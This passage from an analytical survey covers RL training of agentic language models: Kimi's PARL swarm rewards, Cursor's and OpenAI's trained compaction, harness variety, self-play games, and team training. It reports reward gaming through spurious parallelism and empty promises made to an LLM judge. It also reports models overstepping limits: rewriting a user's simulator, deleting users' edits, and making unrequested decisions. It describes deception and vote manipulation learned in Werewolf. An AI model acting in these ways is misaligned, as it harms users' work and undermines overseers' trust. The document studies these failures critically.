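Freezing the subagents keeps the orchestrator's environment stable and also avoids having to divide credit for the result among the agents. Moonshot points out that a final answer can be right even if some subagents did poorly, or wrong even if some did well, so the update excludes the subagents' text. To save compute, the company starts with small subagents and later switches to larger ones. The switch changes the orchestrator's environment, but the company chooses when that happens.

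The reward has three parts:

r_PARL = λ1·r_parallel + λ2·r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for launching subagents, and the second rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result.

The first term is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator ends up doing everything itself. Suppose that early in training it succeeds 50 percent of the time alone but only 40 percent of the time when it delegates, because its instructions are still poor. If success earned a reward of 1 and nothing else were rewarded, training would discourage delegation before the orchestrator had practised it. An extra 0.2 for launching subagents raises the average reward for delegating to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising delegation.

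But the orchestrator can now raise its average to 0.7 by launching subagents with nothing useful to do and solving the task itself, which is spurious parallelism. The second term discourages this by rewarding subtasks that subagents finish. An orchestrator could presumably still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, and this may be one reason why Moonshot gradually reduces λ1 and λ2 to zero, so that only r_perf counts by the end of training. The main text of the report doesn't give the starting weights or the schedule.

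### Counting the critical steps

Once the bonuses are gone, a limit on time still favours delegation. Moonshot limits each episode by its critical steps, a measure modelled on the critical path in project planning, which is the longest chain of jobs that have to wait for one another:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

For each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent in the group. Suppose a task takes 3 steps by the orchestrator and 35 steps that it can hand to four subagents in a single stage.

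| Arrangement | Orchestrator | Slowest subagent | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything in sequence | – | – | 38 |
| Subagents take 5, 5, 5 and 20 steps | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Subagents take 9, 9, 9 and 8 steps | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The total work is 38 steps in every row. With a limit of 15 critical steps, only the even split would finish in time, so an orchestrator that divides work badly loses reward even if each subagent is competent. Adding an idle fifth subagent would leave the count at 12, so padding the team neither helps nor hurts on this measure. The measure also doesn't include total work, so a hundred subagents taking nine steps each would still count as 12.

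The training tasks also encourage the model to delegate, though the prompts contain no instruction to do so. Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that call for many independent sources or for several lines of reasoning that come together late, and added jobs such as analysing long documents and downloading many files. A single agent would have trouble finishing these tasks within its step limit.

### What the swarm results show

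Moonshot tested the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp contains hard web research questions, and WideSearch contains tasks that require collecting a broad range of facts. Moonshot's own Swarm Bench includes tasks that involve reading more than 100 documents and writing more than 100,000 words.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 as a swarm | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 77.9 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
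| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Much of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may come from having more context space. The single agent in that comparison had no way to manage a full context window. With a simple rule that discards its accumulated history, it scored 74.9, which is 3.5 points below the swarm. In a swarm, each subagent has its own window and returns only what matters, so the orchestrator's window fills slowly. The gain on Swarm Bench is harder to discount, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

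The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. As the target level rose from 30 to 70 percent, the single agent's time went from about 1.8 units to more than 7, and the swarm's went from about 0.6 to 1.6. Moonshot calls the swarm's time nearly constant, though it more than doubled. These figures measure waiting time, not total compute.

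None of these results isolates the effect of PARL. In the report, accuracy on the training tasks and the degree of parallelism rose together during training, so the orchestrator evidently learned something. But the main text has no benchmark scores for an orchestrator with the same tools and subagents and no PARL training. A capable model might get part of the gain just from being told it may delegate.

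Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a page on Moonshot's product site, describes the later K2.6 as directing up to 300 subagents over up to 4,000 steps, while the main agent takes 15. The limits for K2.5 were 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. If 300 subagents split 4,000 steps evenly in one stage, the slowest would take 14, and adding the main agent's 15 would give 29 critical steps. These numbers are upper limits, and Moonshot has not disclosed how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's.

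PARL prepares a model for a narrow range of interactions with other agents. The orchestrator's partners are frozen models from Moonshot's own training that have no goals of their own and report only to the orchestrator, so it never has to deal with unfamiliar or competing agents. PARL also doesn't train a model to be a good subagent.

### Summaries that share the final reward

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, used K2.5 as the starting point for Composer 2, released in March 2026. It first trained the model on a large amount of additional code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how to train compaction along with everything else.

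In most products the harness handles compaction, either by sending a long, carefully written prompt to a model that summarizes the history or by dropping the oldest text. Cursor trains its model to do this itself. When the history reaches a set length, the harness inserts a short request for a summary. The model thinks about what to keep, writes the summary, and continues from a new context that contains the summary and a few other items, such as its plan and remaining tasks. A single training rollout can include several of these contexts, linked by summaries.

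Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model wrote in the chain, so when the code is good, the update reinforces the summaries as well as the edits. A known weakness of using a single final score is that it also discourages good steps when the attempt fails. For example, if the model fails because its second summary left out the name of a failing test, the update discourages both that summary and the first one, even if the first was excellent.

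Because rollouts no longer share a prompt after the first summary, Cursor compares whole chains, which all start from the same task. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose all four rollouts of a task are correct, but one gets a reward of 0.99 instead of 1 because it is wordier. The standard formula gives the wordy one an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only failure in the group. Subtracting only the mean gives it −0.0075, compared with −0.75 if it had failed. This difference matters more as developers add small rewards for style or delegation to the main one. Moonshot's formula for K2.5 also subtracts only the mean.

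*Training Composer for longer horizons*, a post by Cassano and Rush on Cursor's website, compares the trained summaries with those produced by a heavily tuned prompt. The prompt is thousands of tokens long and has nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. Its summaries average more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needs little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. The researchers tested both on difficult programming tasks, with compaction after 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. In both settings, the trained summaries halved the error from compaction and used a fifth of the tokens.

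Of all these accounts, this comparison comes closest to an ablation, because it changes the compaction method and keeps the task the same. But Cassano and Rush don't define "error from compaction", which presumably means the score lost by working from a summary instead of the full history. A model trained on its own short summaries may also have learned to read that format better, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity and not from a better choice of what to keep.

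In one of their examples, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns on getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor, and at one point it condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. The summary lists the goal, the faults already fixed and the steps left for "the next assistant". It also records that the model had rewritten the simulator's memory handling. The user had supplied the simulator and asked for a program that would run on it, so it is debatable whether the model was allowed to change it. The model that continues from the summary takes that decision as settled, and if the work ends in a pass, the final reward reinforces the decision along with the rest of the work.

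Chroma, which makes search databases, trained its model Context-1 to delete documents it had already retrieved, according to *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*. Deleting them frees space in the model's context for more searching.

### OpenAI's trained compaction

OpenAI announced trained compaction four months before Composer 2. Its *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduces the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In Codex, the model compacts its session whenever it nears the limit of its context window, as many times as the task requires. OpenAI says that the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and that it worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

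The announcement gives too little detail for researchers to assess the training. It does not explain how OpenAI scored the summaries or whether the summaries received the final reward, as Cursor's did. It also omits the length of the training rollouts and any comparison with the same model using an ordinary summarizing prompt.

OpenAI reports that the new model scored 77.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, compared with 73.7 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, it scored 58.1 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for the older model. But OpenAI ran the new model at "extra high" reasoning effort and the old one at "high", and the underlying model had also changed, so it is unclear how much compaction contributed to these gains, if at all.

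How much compaction matters also depends on the size of the context window. K2.5 had a window of 256,000 tokens, and discarding old history raised its BrowseComp score by 14.3 points. K3 has a window of a million tokens, and its launch post (Kimi, 2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2 with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 with the full window and no compaction. A million-token window is apparently enough for research questions of that length, but it would not be enough for a task that runs to many millions of tokens.

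### One harness or several

Cursor takes unusual care to match its training harness to the one in use. It runs a shadow copy of the software behind its product, so that tools such as code search behave in training as they do for customers. Each task has its own virtual machine with a complete development environment. Some differences are deliberate. In training, Cursor checks the arguments of tool calls more strictly to make the model more precise, and it sometimes removes tools to make the model easier to steer.

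Cursor's results suggest how much the harness can affect a model's score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers bug fixes in several programming languages, Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5, but Cursor measured 65.1 for the same model in its own harness. Composer 2 scored 73.7 in Cursor's harness, so the extra training added 8.6 points by Cursor's measurement of the base model, or 0.7 by Moonshot's. The two companies probably used different prompts as well as different tools, so the harness may not account for the whole difference. An unfamiliar harness doesn't always lower a model's score. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5, another Chinese model, scored higher in Cursor's harness than its developer reported, though it scored lower than reported on SWE-bench Multilingual.

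The gain is much larger on CursorBench, where K2.5 scores 36.0 and Composer 2 scores 61.3. The tasks come from real sessions by Cursor's engineers. The requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public benchmarks, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench sets. This makes the test more realistic for Cursor's customers, but Cursor also wrote the test, built the harness and trained the model for both.

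Training in one harness suits a company whose model runs in one product, but Moonshot releases K3's weights, and customers run the model in many kinds of software. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), an independent commentary, describes how Moonshot switched among five harnesses during training: Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. The purpose was to keep the model from memorizing one set of tool names and prompt formats. There is a little evidence that this worked, since K3 scored 67.5 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, which is not among the five listed. This is a single benchmark, and Moonshot would have to train a version of K3 in one harness to show that the variety was responsible.

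Variety in training helps a model only with the features that vary. Kimi trained K3 with all its earlier reasoning kept in context, and warns that output may become "highly unstable" if a harness fails to pass that reasoning back or if a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session. Kimi has left this gap in training coverage open and advises customers to use compatible software and avoid switching to K3 mid-session.

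Moonshot had found a similar problem with token limits. Models trained under a strict limit made poor use of extra tokens when they later had them, and tended to cut their reasoning short. To address this, Moonshot alternated between training phases with and without a limit. In a test on the earlier K2 Thinking model, this reduced output by 25 to 30 percent with little loss of performance.

### Separate teachers, one student

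A developer can also train separate models for separate conditions and merge them afterwards, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. According to the commentary on K3, DeepSeek introduced it with V4, which had more than ten specialist teachers. K3 had nine. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes four teachers. One specializes in working across three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), another in long programming and cybersecurity tasks, a third in everyday coding and terminal work, and the last in general tasks such as web search and multi-turn conversation.

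The student attempts a task itself, and the teacher for that kind of task then rates every token the student wrote. If the teacher gives a token probability q and the student gives it probability p, the token's advantage is

a = clip( log(q/p), −c, c )

Take c = 1. If the student gave a tool call's first token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, so the update makes that token more likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the logarithm is about −1.39, which the formula clips to −1.

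This stage is attractive for long tasks because feedback arrives at every token instead of once at the end, which removes much of the credit assignment problem. The problem remains for the teacher models, which still learn from rewards. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained one such teacher with GRPO on terminal, programming and search tasks, with 16 attempts per prompt and a limit of two hours per attempt. That limit is long by 2025 standards but well short of the day-long sessions that OpenAI reported.

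Merging specialists can also leave gaps. In IQuest-Q1, each task has one teacher, and separate models specialize in unfamiliar harnesses and long tasks. A two-day job in an unusual harness requires both skills at once. The student may well combine them, but the method does not guarantee it, and testing each skill separately would not reveal a failure to combine them.

### Side effects that developers noticed

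OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting or reverting work, when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. The company then added a simulated user to the training environment, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). This "user model" made conflicting edits during the rollout, and the model being trained earned a reward for leaving them in place.

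This training comes closest, of all the training described in these accounts, to extending the safety argument to a new condition, because OpenAI both added a second party to the environment and changed the reward to cover how the model treats that party. But the reward is narrow. A model can satisfy it by never undoing anyone's edit, even an obvious mistake that the user would want to hear about. OpenAI also built a new evaluation to check that the training had worked, but it tests the same kind of situation, so it gives little evidence of what the model would do if the conflicting edits came from another company's agent.

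Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request, and attributes this to training that emphasized long and difficult tasks. The explanation is plausible, because stopping to ask a question earns no reward in an environment where nobody answers. But Moonshot offers no experiment to support it, and advises customers to address the problem themselves by writing explicit limits into their instructions.

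Cursor's researchers saw Composer begin to put long stretches of reasoning into code comments and sometimes ignore every tool except the terminal. They monitored training for such habits and added rewards as needed, in addition to the existing ones for coding style, communication and finishing to-do items. In practice, then, people maintain the hybrid reward by watching for each new exploit and patching it by hand. This works for habits that are visible in single rollouts, but it would be much harder to catch a habit that causes problems only weeks later, such as leaving code that is hard to maintain.

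According to the comparison of Kimi, Cursor and Chroma, Cursor also runs reinforcement learning in real time on production traffic. This matches deployment at least as closely as any simulated environment could, since the tasks and the harness are the customers' own. But if the reward depends on customers' reactions over more than one session, training could favour patches that bring customers back over patches that solve their problems.

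### Coverage of the five conditions

Sorted by the five conditions, the four main accounts cover the following. A dash means that the accounts cited here describe no such training.

| Model | (a) Context replaced during a task | (b) Memory between tasks | (c) Effects on later episodes | (d) Other agents | (e) Deployment harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Partly: subagents keep each context short | – | – | Frozen subagents | Yes |
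| Composer 2 | Yes, with rewarded summaries | – | – | – | Yes, with deliberate exceptions |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Yes, method undisclosed | – | – | A simulated user who edits files | Partly: tasks designed for Codex |
| Kimi K3 | Million-token rollouts | – | – | – | Several, in rotation |

The entry for K3 under (d) is a little surprising, because the product uses other agents. In one of Kimi's examples, more than 20 subagents work simultaneously on data from 391 gravitational-wave events. Moonshot may well have trained K3 with PARL, as it did K2.5 and K2.6, but neither the launch post nor the abstract of the technical report mentions PARL. Cursor names multi-agent coordination as a goal for future training.

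The two empty columns are more significant. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions "persistent rollout and sandbox states", which most likely means that Moonshot can pause a very long attempt, with all its files and running programs, and resume it later. That would make a single episode longer, but it would not give the model memory of earlier episodes.

Companies may do more than they publish. Noam Brown described OpenAI's training with other agents in interviews, and the Codex-Max announcement gives few details about the method it advertises. The companies' silence about memory between tasks could be due to commercial secrecy or to the difficulty of the problem. Developers can reward a summary when the task ends, perhaps hours later, but they couldn't score a note for how much it helps with next month's task until that task had been run.

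## Experiments that train models by play against copies of themselves

In self-play, a model's opponents or partners are copies of itself, so they improve whenever it does. Moonshot instead froze the subagents that K2.5's orchestrator worked with, so they stayed the same while it learned.

Self-play is much older than language models. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used it in the early 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with records of human games, and AlphaZero then learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. OpenAI Five used it to learn the team video game Dota 2.

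Self-play needs no human labels, because the rules of the game determine who won. It also matches the model with an opponent of equal strength, so the model wins about half its games however good it becomes. A weak model that played only much stronger opponents would lose every game and learn nothing from the results, as happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails.

### Three small games and eight reasoning tests

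*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play in games to improve language models' general reasoning. The models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade five resources that they value differently. All three games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

One model plays both sides of a game. Each prompt describes the position in text and identifies which player the model is. The model reasons, then gives a move in a set format. The software updates the position and prompts the same model as the other player. Each side receives a reward only at the end of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), and the training update uses the moves of both sides.

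Moving first helps: late in training, the first player won 62.4 percent of games. To avoid the misleading advantages that come from pooling rewards across roles, the researchers keep a separate running average b for each game and role:

b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R, and A = R − b

If no games are drawn, a first player who wins 62.4 percent of the time has an average reward of about 0.25. A win as first player then gets an advantage of 0.75, and a win as second player gets 1.25. When the researchers removed the separate baselines for the two roles, the model's reasoning fell from about 2,000 characters per move to almost none, and its score on mathematics tests dropped from 35 to 12 percent.

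The main results are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involve games.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7 |
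| Kuhn poker against copies | 43.4 |
| All three games against copies | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| Mathematics problems, then the three games | 47.9 |

The runs against two fixed opponents are the most useful controls. They used the same game and format as self-play but left the model no better than before training, so practice with the format cannot explain the gain from self-play. Imitation gave about half the improvement that self-play did, and doubling the number of games to imitate did not increase it. Self-play also beat imitation across three random seeds, scoring 44.5 ± 0.5 compared with 39.6 ± 0.4.

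It is less clear why poker should help with mathematics. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for three reasoning habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions, which they describe as near-perfect transfer. But working through cases is common in mathematics anyway, so the two percentages could match even if the habit did not carry over from the games.

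The gain also depends heavily on the starting model. Three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but an instruction-tuned Llama model gained 2.0 and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Other training may therefore be able to bring out much of the ability that self-play adds to a base model.

A follow-up paper, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It first trained four models to imitate a larger model's games, then applied self-play. On its set of 13 tests, imitating the larger model's play in SPIRAL's three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5 to 60.6, and self-play on those games added only 1.9 points. For the other three models, self-play added between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

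Training on a wider variety of games helped somewhat. The researchers had a language model write 26 new games inside fixed templates, so that it could not alter the code that assigns rewards. A model from a different family then reimplemented each game from its description alone, and the software discarded any game whose two versions gave different results. Imitation training on the same number of recorded games gave an average score of 59.1 with 4 families of games and 63.5 with 23.

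With hundreds of variants, each one comes up too rarely for a running average to be reliable. *GameSmith* instead estimates the baseline from the other plays of the same variant in the current batch, combined with a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the player's role. Self-play with this baseline added 0.3 to 2.8 points after imitation. With SPIRAL's baseline on the same games, the change ranged from −0.6 to +1.7 points.

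### One model plays everyone in a conversation

Board games have few legal moves and clear winners, unlike most interactions between people. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to conversations. At each turn, one model writes a line for every participant, each from a separate prompt that gives that participant's character and goal. All the lines then join the shared history before the next turn.

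The researchers use PPO instead of GRPO, because GRPO compares independent attempts at the same prompt, and the participants in a conversation don't produce those. They first estimate how much each turn contributed to the final reward and then distribute that credit over the words in the turn.

The paper's first experiment uses SOTOPIA, a collection of two-person scenes in which the participants' goals usually conflict. In one, a grower wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a retailer wants to pay $1.50. At the end of each scene, GPT-5 scores each participant on seven criteria, including whether they reached their goal, kept their secret and preserved the relationship. Each participant's reward is the sum of their scores.

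Average scores in self-play would be a poor measure of improvement, since one side's gain is often the other's loss. The researchers therefore had the trained model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, hold 100 conversations with the untrained one. The trained model did better on the criteria used in training, and by a wider margin on five new ones, such as empathy and willingness to compromise. However, GPT-5 graded both the training and the test, so the model may have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly. A different judge or a human panel would have been a better check.

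One of the new criteria rewards what the researchers call strategic commitment. In their example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. But the episode ends that evening, so the character never has to keep the promise. An empty promise that persuades the judge earns as much reward as a sincere one, and the training has no later episode in which the character could be penalized for breaking it.

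The second experiment used the party game Werewolf, which has more than two players. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. The rest try to identify them, and everyone votes to eliminate a player each round. A version of Qwen3-4B played every role. Members of the winning side received a reward of 1 and the losers 0, with a reduced reward for players eliminated early. After training, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent.

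Jiang and colleagues also counted kinds of behaviour. Werewolves who survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for those eliminated. For manipulating votes, the figures were 43 and 26 percent. Among villagers, 51 percent of survivors and 34 percent of those eliminated had recognized a deception. These figures suggest that deception works in Werewolf, as it is designed to. Because they compare survivors with eliminated players and not the trained model with the untrained one, they do not show how much more the model deceived after training.

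The researchers report that training on Werewolf failed easily without safeguards. One side always wins, so even when the players talk nonsense, every line from the winner gets credit. The models began to repeat the instructions and mix languages. To counter this, the researchers first trained the model on games by human experts, then had GPT-5 check each line and withhold credit from bad ones. They stopped training when too many lines failed the check.

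### Models that invent tasks for themselves

In another form of self-play, one copy of a model sets a problem and another solves it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, do this with software. One role plants a bug in a real codebase and writes tests that expose it, and the other repairs it. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the role that plants the bug earns

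- 1 − 1.8·s when s is between 0 and 1
- −0.8 when every attempt or no attempt succeeds
- −1 when the bug fails a set of automatic checks

The first role earns about 0.78 for a bug that the solver fixes one time in eight, and 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time. This pushes the first role towards problems that are hard but possible, and the difficulty rises as the solver improves. The software also deletes the repository's history before the solver starts, so the solver can't copy the original code from it.

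With a plain prompt, the bugs became trivial one-line changes from which the solver learned little. Asking the model to delete whole sections of code or undo past changes worked better. The method also turned failed repairs into new bugs, to give the solver a wider variety. It raised the score of Meta's model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and it beat training on human-written tasks throughout.

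*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the model act as a designer that writes whole environments as short programs, each with a hint. The designer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it. If the solver scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the designer's reward is 0.6. A trivial or impossible environment earns no reward, because the hint makes no difference. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests. *Search Self-play* (2025) applies a similar division of roles to web research and uses retrieved documents to check that the answers are correct.

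These methods widen the range of tasks, but the solver still works alone. The copy that planted the bug has finished before the solver opens the codebase, so it cannot answer questions, change its plan or react to what the solver does. For the solver, the situation is the same as in the leap-year task, except that the task has a different author.

### From copies to strangers

The habits that copies share matter more in some games than in others. In a two-player zero-sum game, some strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) point out in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that self-play provably finds such a strategy in some of these games, given enough computing power and a large enough model. An unfamiliar opponent then can't do better against the model, on average, than a copy could.

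Cooperation has no such guarantee, because copies may rely on conventions that other agents haven't learned. Researchers can test for this by pairing agents from separate training runs, a method called cross-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did so with five independently trained versions of a driving agent, which is not a language model. The mixed pairs did about as well as pairs of copies, so these agents did not depend on private conventions.

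Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained GPT-3.5 on a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Both players score zero if their final proposals don't match. Otherwise, each receives the sum of both scores in the cooperative version and only its own score in the semi-competitive version. The researchers had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it to imitate the games with above-average scores, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They tested the models with crowd workers, who played 1,175 games in all and earned money for each point.

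| After training | With a copy | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Score, cooperative game (maximum 19) | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Score, semi-competitive game (maximum 10) | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Games with an agreement, cooperative | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Games with an agreement, semi-competitive | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Games with an efficient deal, cooperative | 89.6% | 38.0% |

A deal is efficient if no change would help one player without hurting the other. Before training, the model had scored 4.6 with people in the cooperative game and 0.8 in the semi-competitive one, so most of the improvement carried over to play with people. But pairs that included a person failed to agree much more often than pairs without one, and found far fewer efficient deals. Human mistakes explain only part of this difference. The model mostly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, which helps with any partner. The researchers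 saw little sign that it had learned to negotiate.

SPIRAL also tested its model against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an opponent it had not trained against. Self-play raised the model's win rate from 17.5 to 54.3 percent at tic-tac-toe and from 21.5 to 53.9 percent at Kuhn poker. At Simple Negotiation the win rate rose from 15.6 to 33.2 percent, but the ordinary instruction-tuned model, without self-play, won 46.2 percent. Self-play did worst relative to ordinary training in Simple Negotiation, the only one of the three games where players have to negotiate in words.

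*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The model was tested on harder games against search programs and near-perfect poker strategies, and its results at one poker game improved by 28.7 percent. *MAGE* (2026) reports that an agent trained over several episodes increased its share of drawn tic-tac-toe games against a strong search program from 81.2 percent to 100 percent by the last episode. Both results fit the theory for zero-sum games. For Hanabi, however, *MARSHAL* reports only the model's scores when playing with copies of itself. Hanabi partners can learn their own meanings for hints, so cross-play between separately trained models would be especially informative there.

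They also tested the model in two existing systems in which agents discuss questions. Average accuracy rose from 72.5 to 76.0 percent in a debate system and from 79.1 to 82.2 percent in AutoGen, where agents cooperate. In the debates, the agents ignored one another or drifted off task less often. These results are good evidence that practice in games can improve teamwork on other tasks, though the agents in each system were apparently all the same model.

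### Narrow strategies and moving in circles

Yuan and colleagues also trained models against fixed expert opponents instead of copies. At tic-tac-toe, the model trained this way scored 88 points when moving first, compared with 75 for the self-play version, but it was worse at the related game Connect Four. The poker model learned to beat its training opponent but scored zero at every game except one of the two kinds of poker.

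Very strong opponents are also harder to learn from. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), a model that imitated better players improved as their level rose, but learned less when they were too far ahead.

Self-play avoids both problems, but the model can cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose a model plays rock too often at rock-paper-scissors. Training teaches it to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the last is no better than the first. Win rates against recent copies can't be used to detect this, because they stay near 50 percent whether the model is improving or cycling. Throughout training, SPIRAL's model won 51 to 52 percent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 12.5 to 67.4 percent over the same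 period, which is the evidence that it was improving.

A common remedy is to keep old versions of the model and sometimes use them as opponents. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use an old version with a set probability and the current version otherwise. They train only a small add-on to the model's weights, so storing many versions takes little space. This method helps the model play well against its earlier versions but doesn't expose it to the strategies of other agents.

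### What competition teaches about dealing with others

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always an equal loss for the other. The reward therefore never favours compromise for its own sake, and two perfectly rational players would have no reason to believe what the other said. Even in SPIRAL's negotiation game, a trade that benefits both players equally brings neither closer to winning. A model trained only on such rewards gets no practice at recognising when another party's gain is also its own.

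Liao, Tomlin and Klein also tested this case by rewarding each player for its own score minus the other's. The model learned to reach valid agreements when it played against copies of itself. Against GPT-4 it did not improve, and in early trials with people even the best versions routinely failed to reach agreement. The same model had worked well with people in the same game under the other two rewards, which suggests that the reward was responsible. However, the researchers also had to loosen their training filter for this version, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

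Some evidence, however, suggests that competitive training does not make a model worse at working with other agents. In Yuan and colleagues' test with AutoGen, the model trained only on competitive poker and the one trained only on cooperative Hanabi both scored 81.5 percent on mathematics and science questions. But the test measured only whether answers were correct, not whether the models were honest or fair.

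There is very little evidence about deception. In the game Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions. SPIRAL's model won 84.0 percent of its games against Gemini, up from 49.6 percent, but the ordinary instruction-tuned model already won 75.5 percent. The win rate also does not separate skill at lying from skill at spotting lies. Apart from work that sets an attacker against a defender to make models safer, none of the zero-sum experiments above tested whether the model became more deceptive or less cooperative outside the games.

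Piche and colleagues measured cooperation after training language models on games that are not zero-sum. Their three games are social dilemmas, in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with its usual labels removed, and the other two involve dividing items or coins. Language models often cooperate at first, presumably because of human text and earlier training, but ordinary reinforcement learning removed this tendency. Every open model the group trained this way became greedy in all three games, although the training did not reward greed as such. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that cooperated too readily at its low reasoning setting.

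Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes the advantage of player 1's move at time t to

A1_t + β·γ·A2_t·(sum of γ^(t−k)·A1_k over earlier moves k)

A1 and A2 are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount. The sum measures how well player 1 has been doing recently. Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −0.2 for player 1 and 1.0 for player 2, and β·γ is 1. If the sum is +0.5, the move's total is −0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = +0.3, and training reinforces it. If the sum is −0.5, the total is −0.7, and training discourages the move. The model learns to be generous while it is doing well and to stop when the other player exploits it.

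Models trained this way earned more together than the greedy ones, and a greedy agent trained against a frozen copy of one did not learn to exploit it. Training requires the other player's rewards, which are available when that player is a copy but rarely would be for another company's agent. Once trained, the model acts only on what it can see, so it could still interact with such an agent when deployed.

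## Experiments that train several models as a team

When players have opposed interests, a developer who wants cooperation has to build it into the training rule, as Piche and colleagues did. This is simpler for a team with a common goal, because one score can reward every member. Researchers have trained such teams to write programs, solve puzzles and search the web, usually with large gains over a single model. But a team also takes more turns, writes more tokens and often has better tools than a model working alone, so the measured gain depends heavily on the comparison chosen.

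### One model or several, one reward or several

A developer has to decide how many sets of weights to train. PettingLLMs, a software framework for training teams, offers three levels of specialization, from lowest to highest. All agents can run the same model and differ only in their instructions, each role can have its own adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a shared model), or each role can have its own full model. A single shared model takes up the least memory and learns from every role's experience, while separate models can specialize.

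Agents can also be trained centrally or separately. Central training uses what every agent saw and did, even if each agent will later act only on its own observations. In separate training, each agent learns from its own record and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

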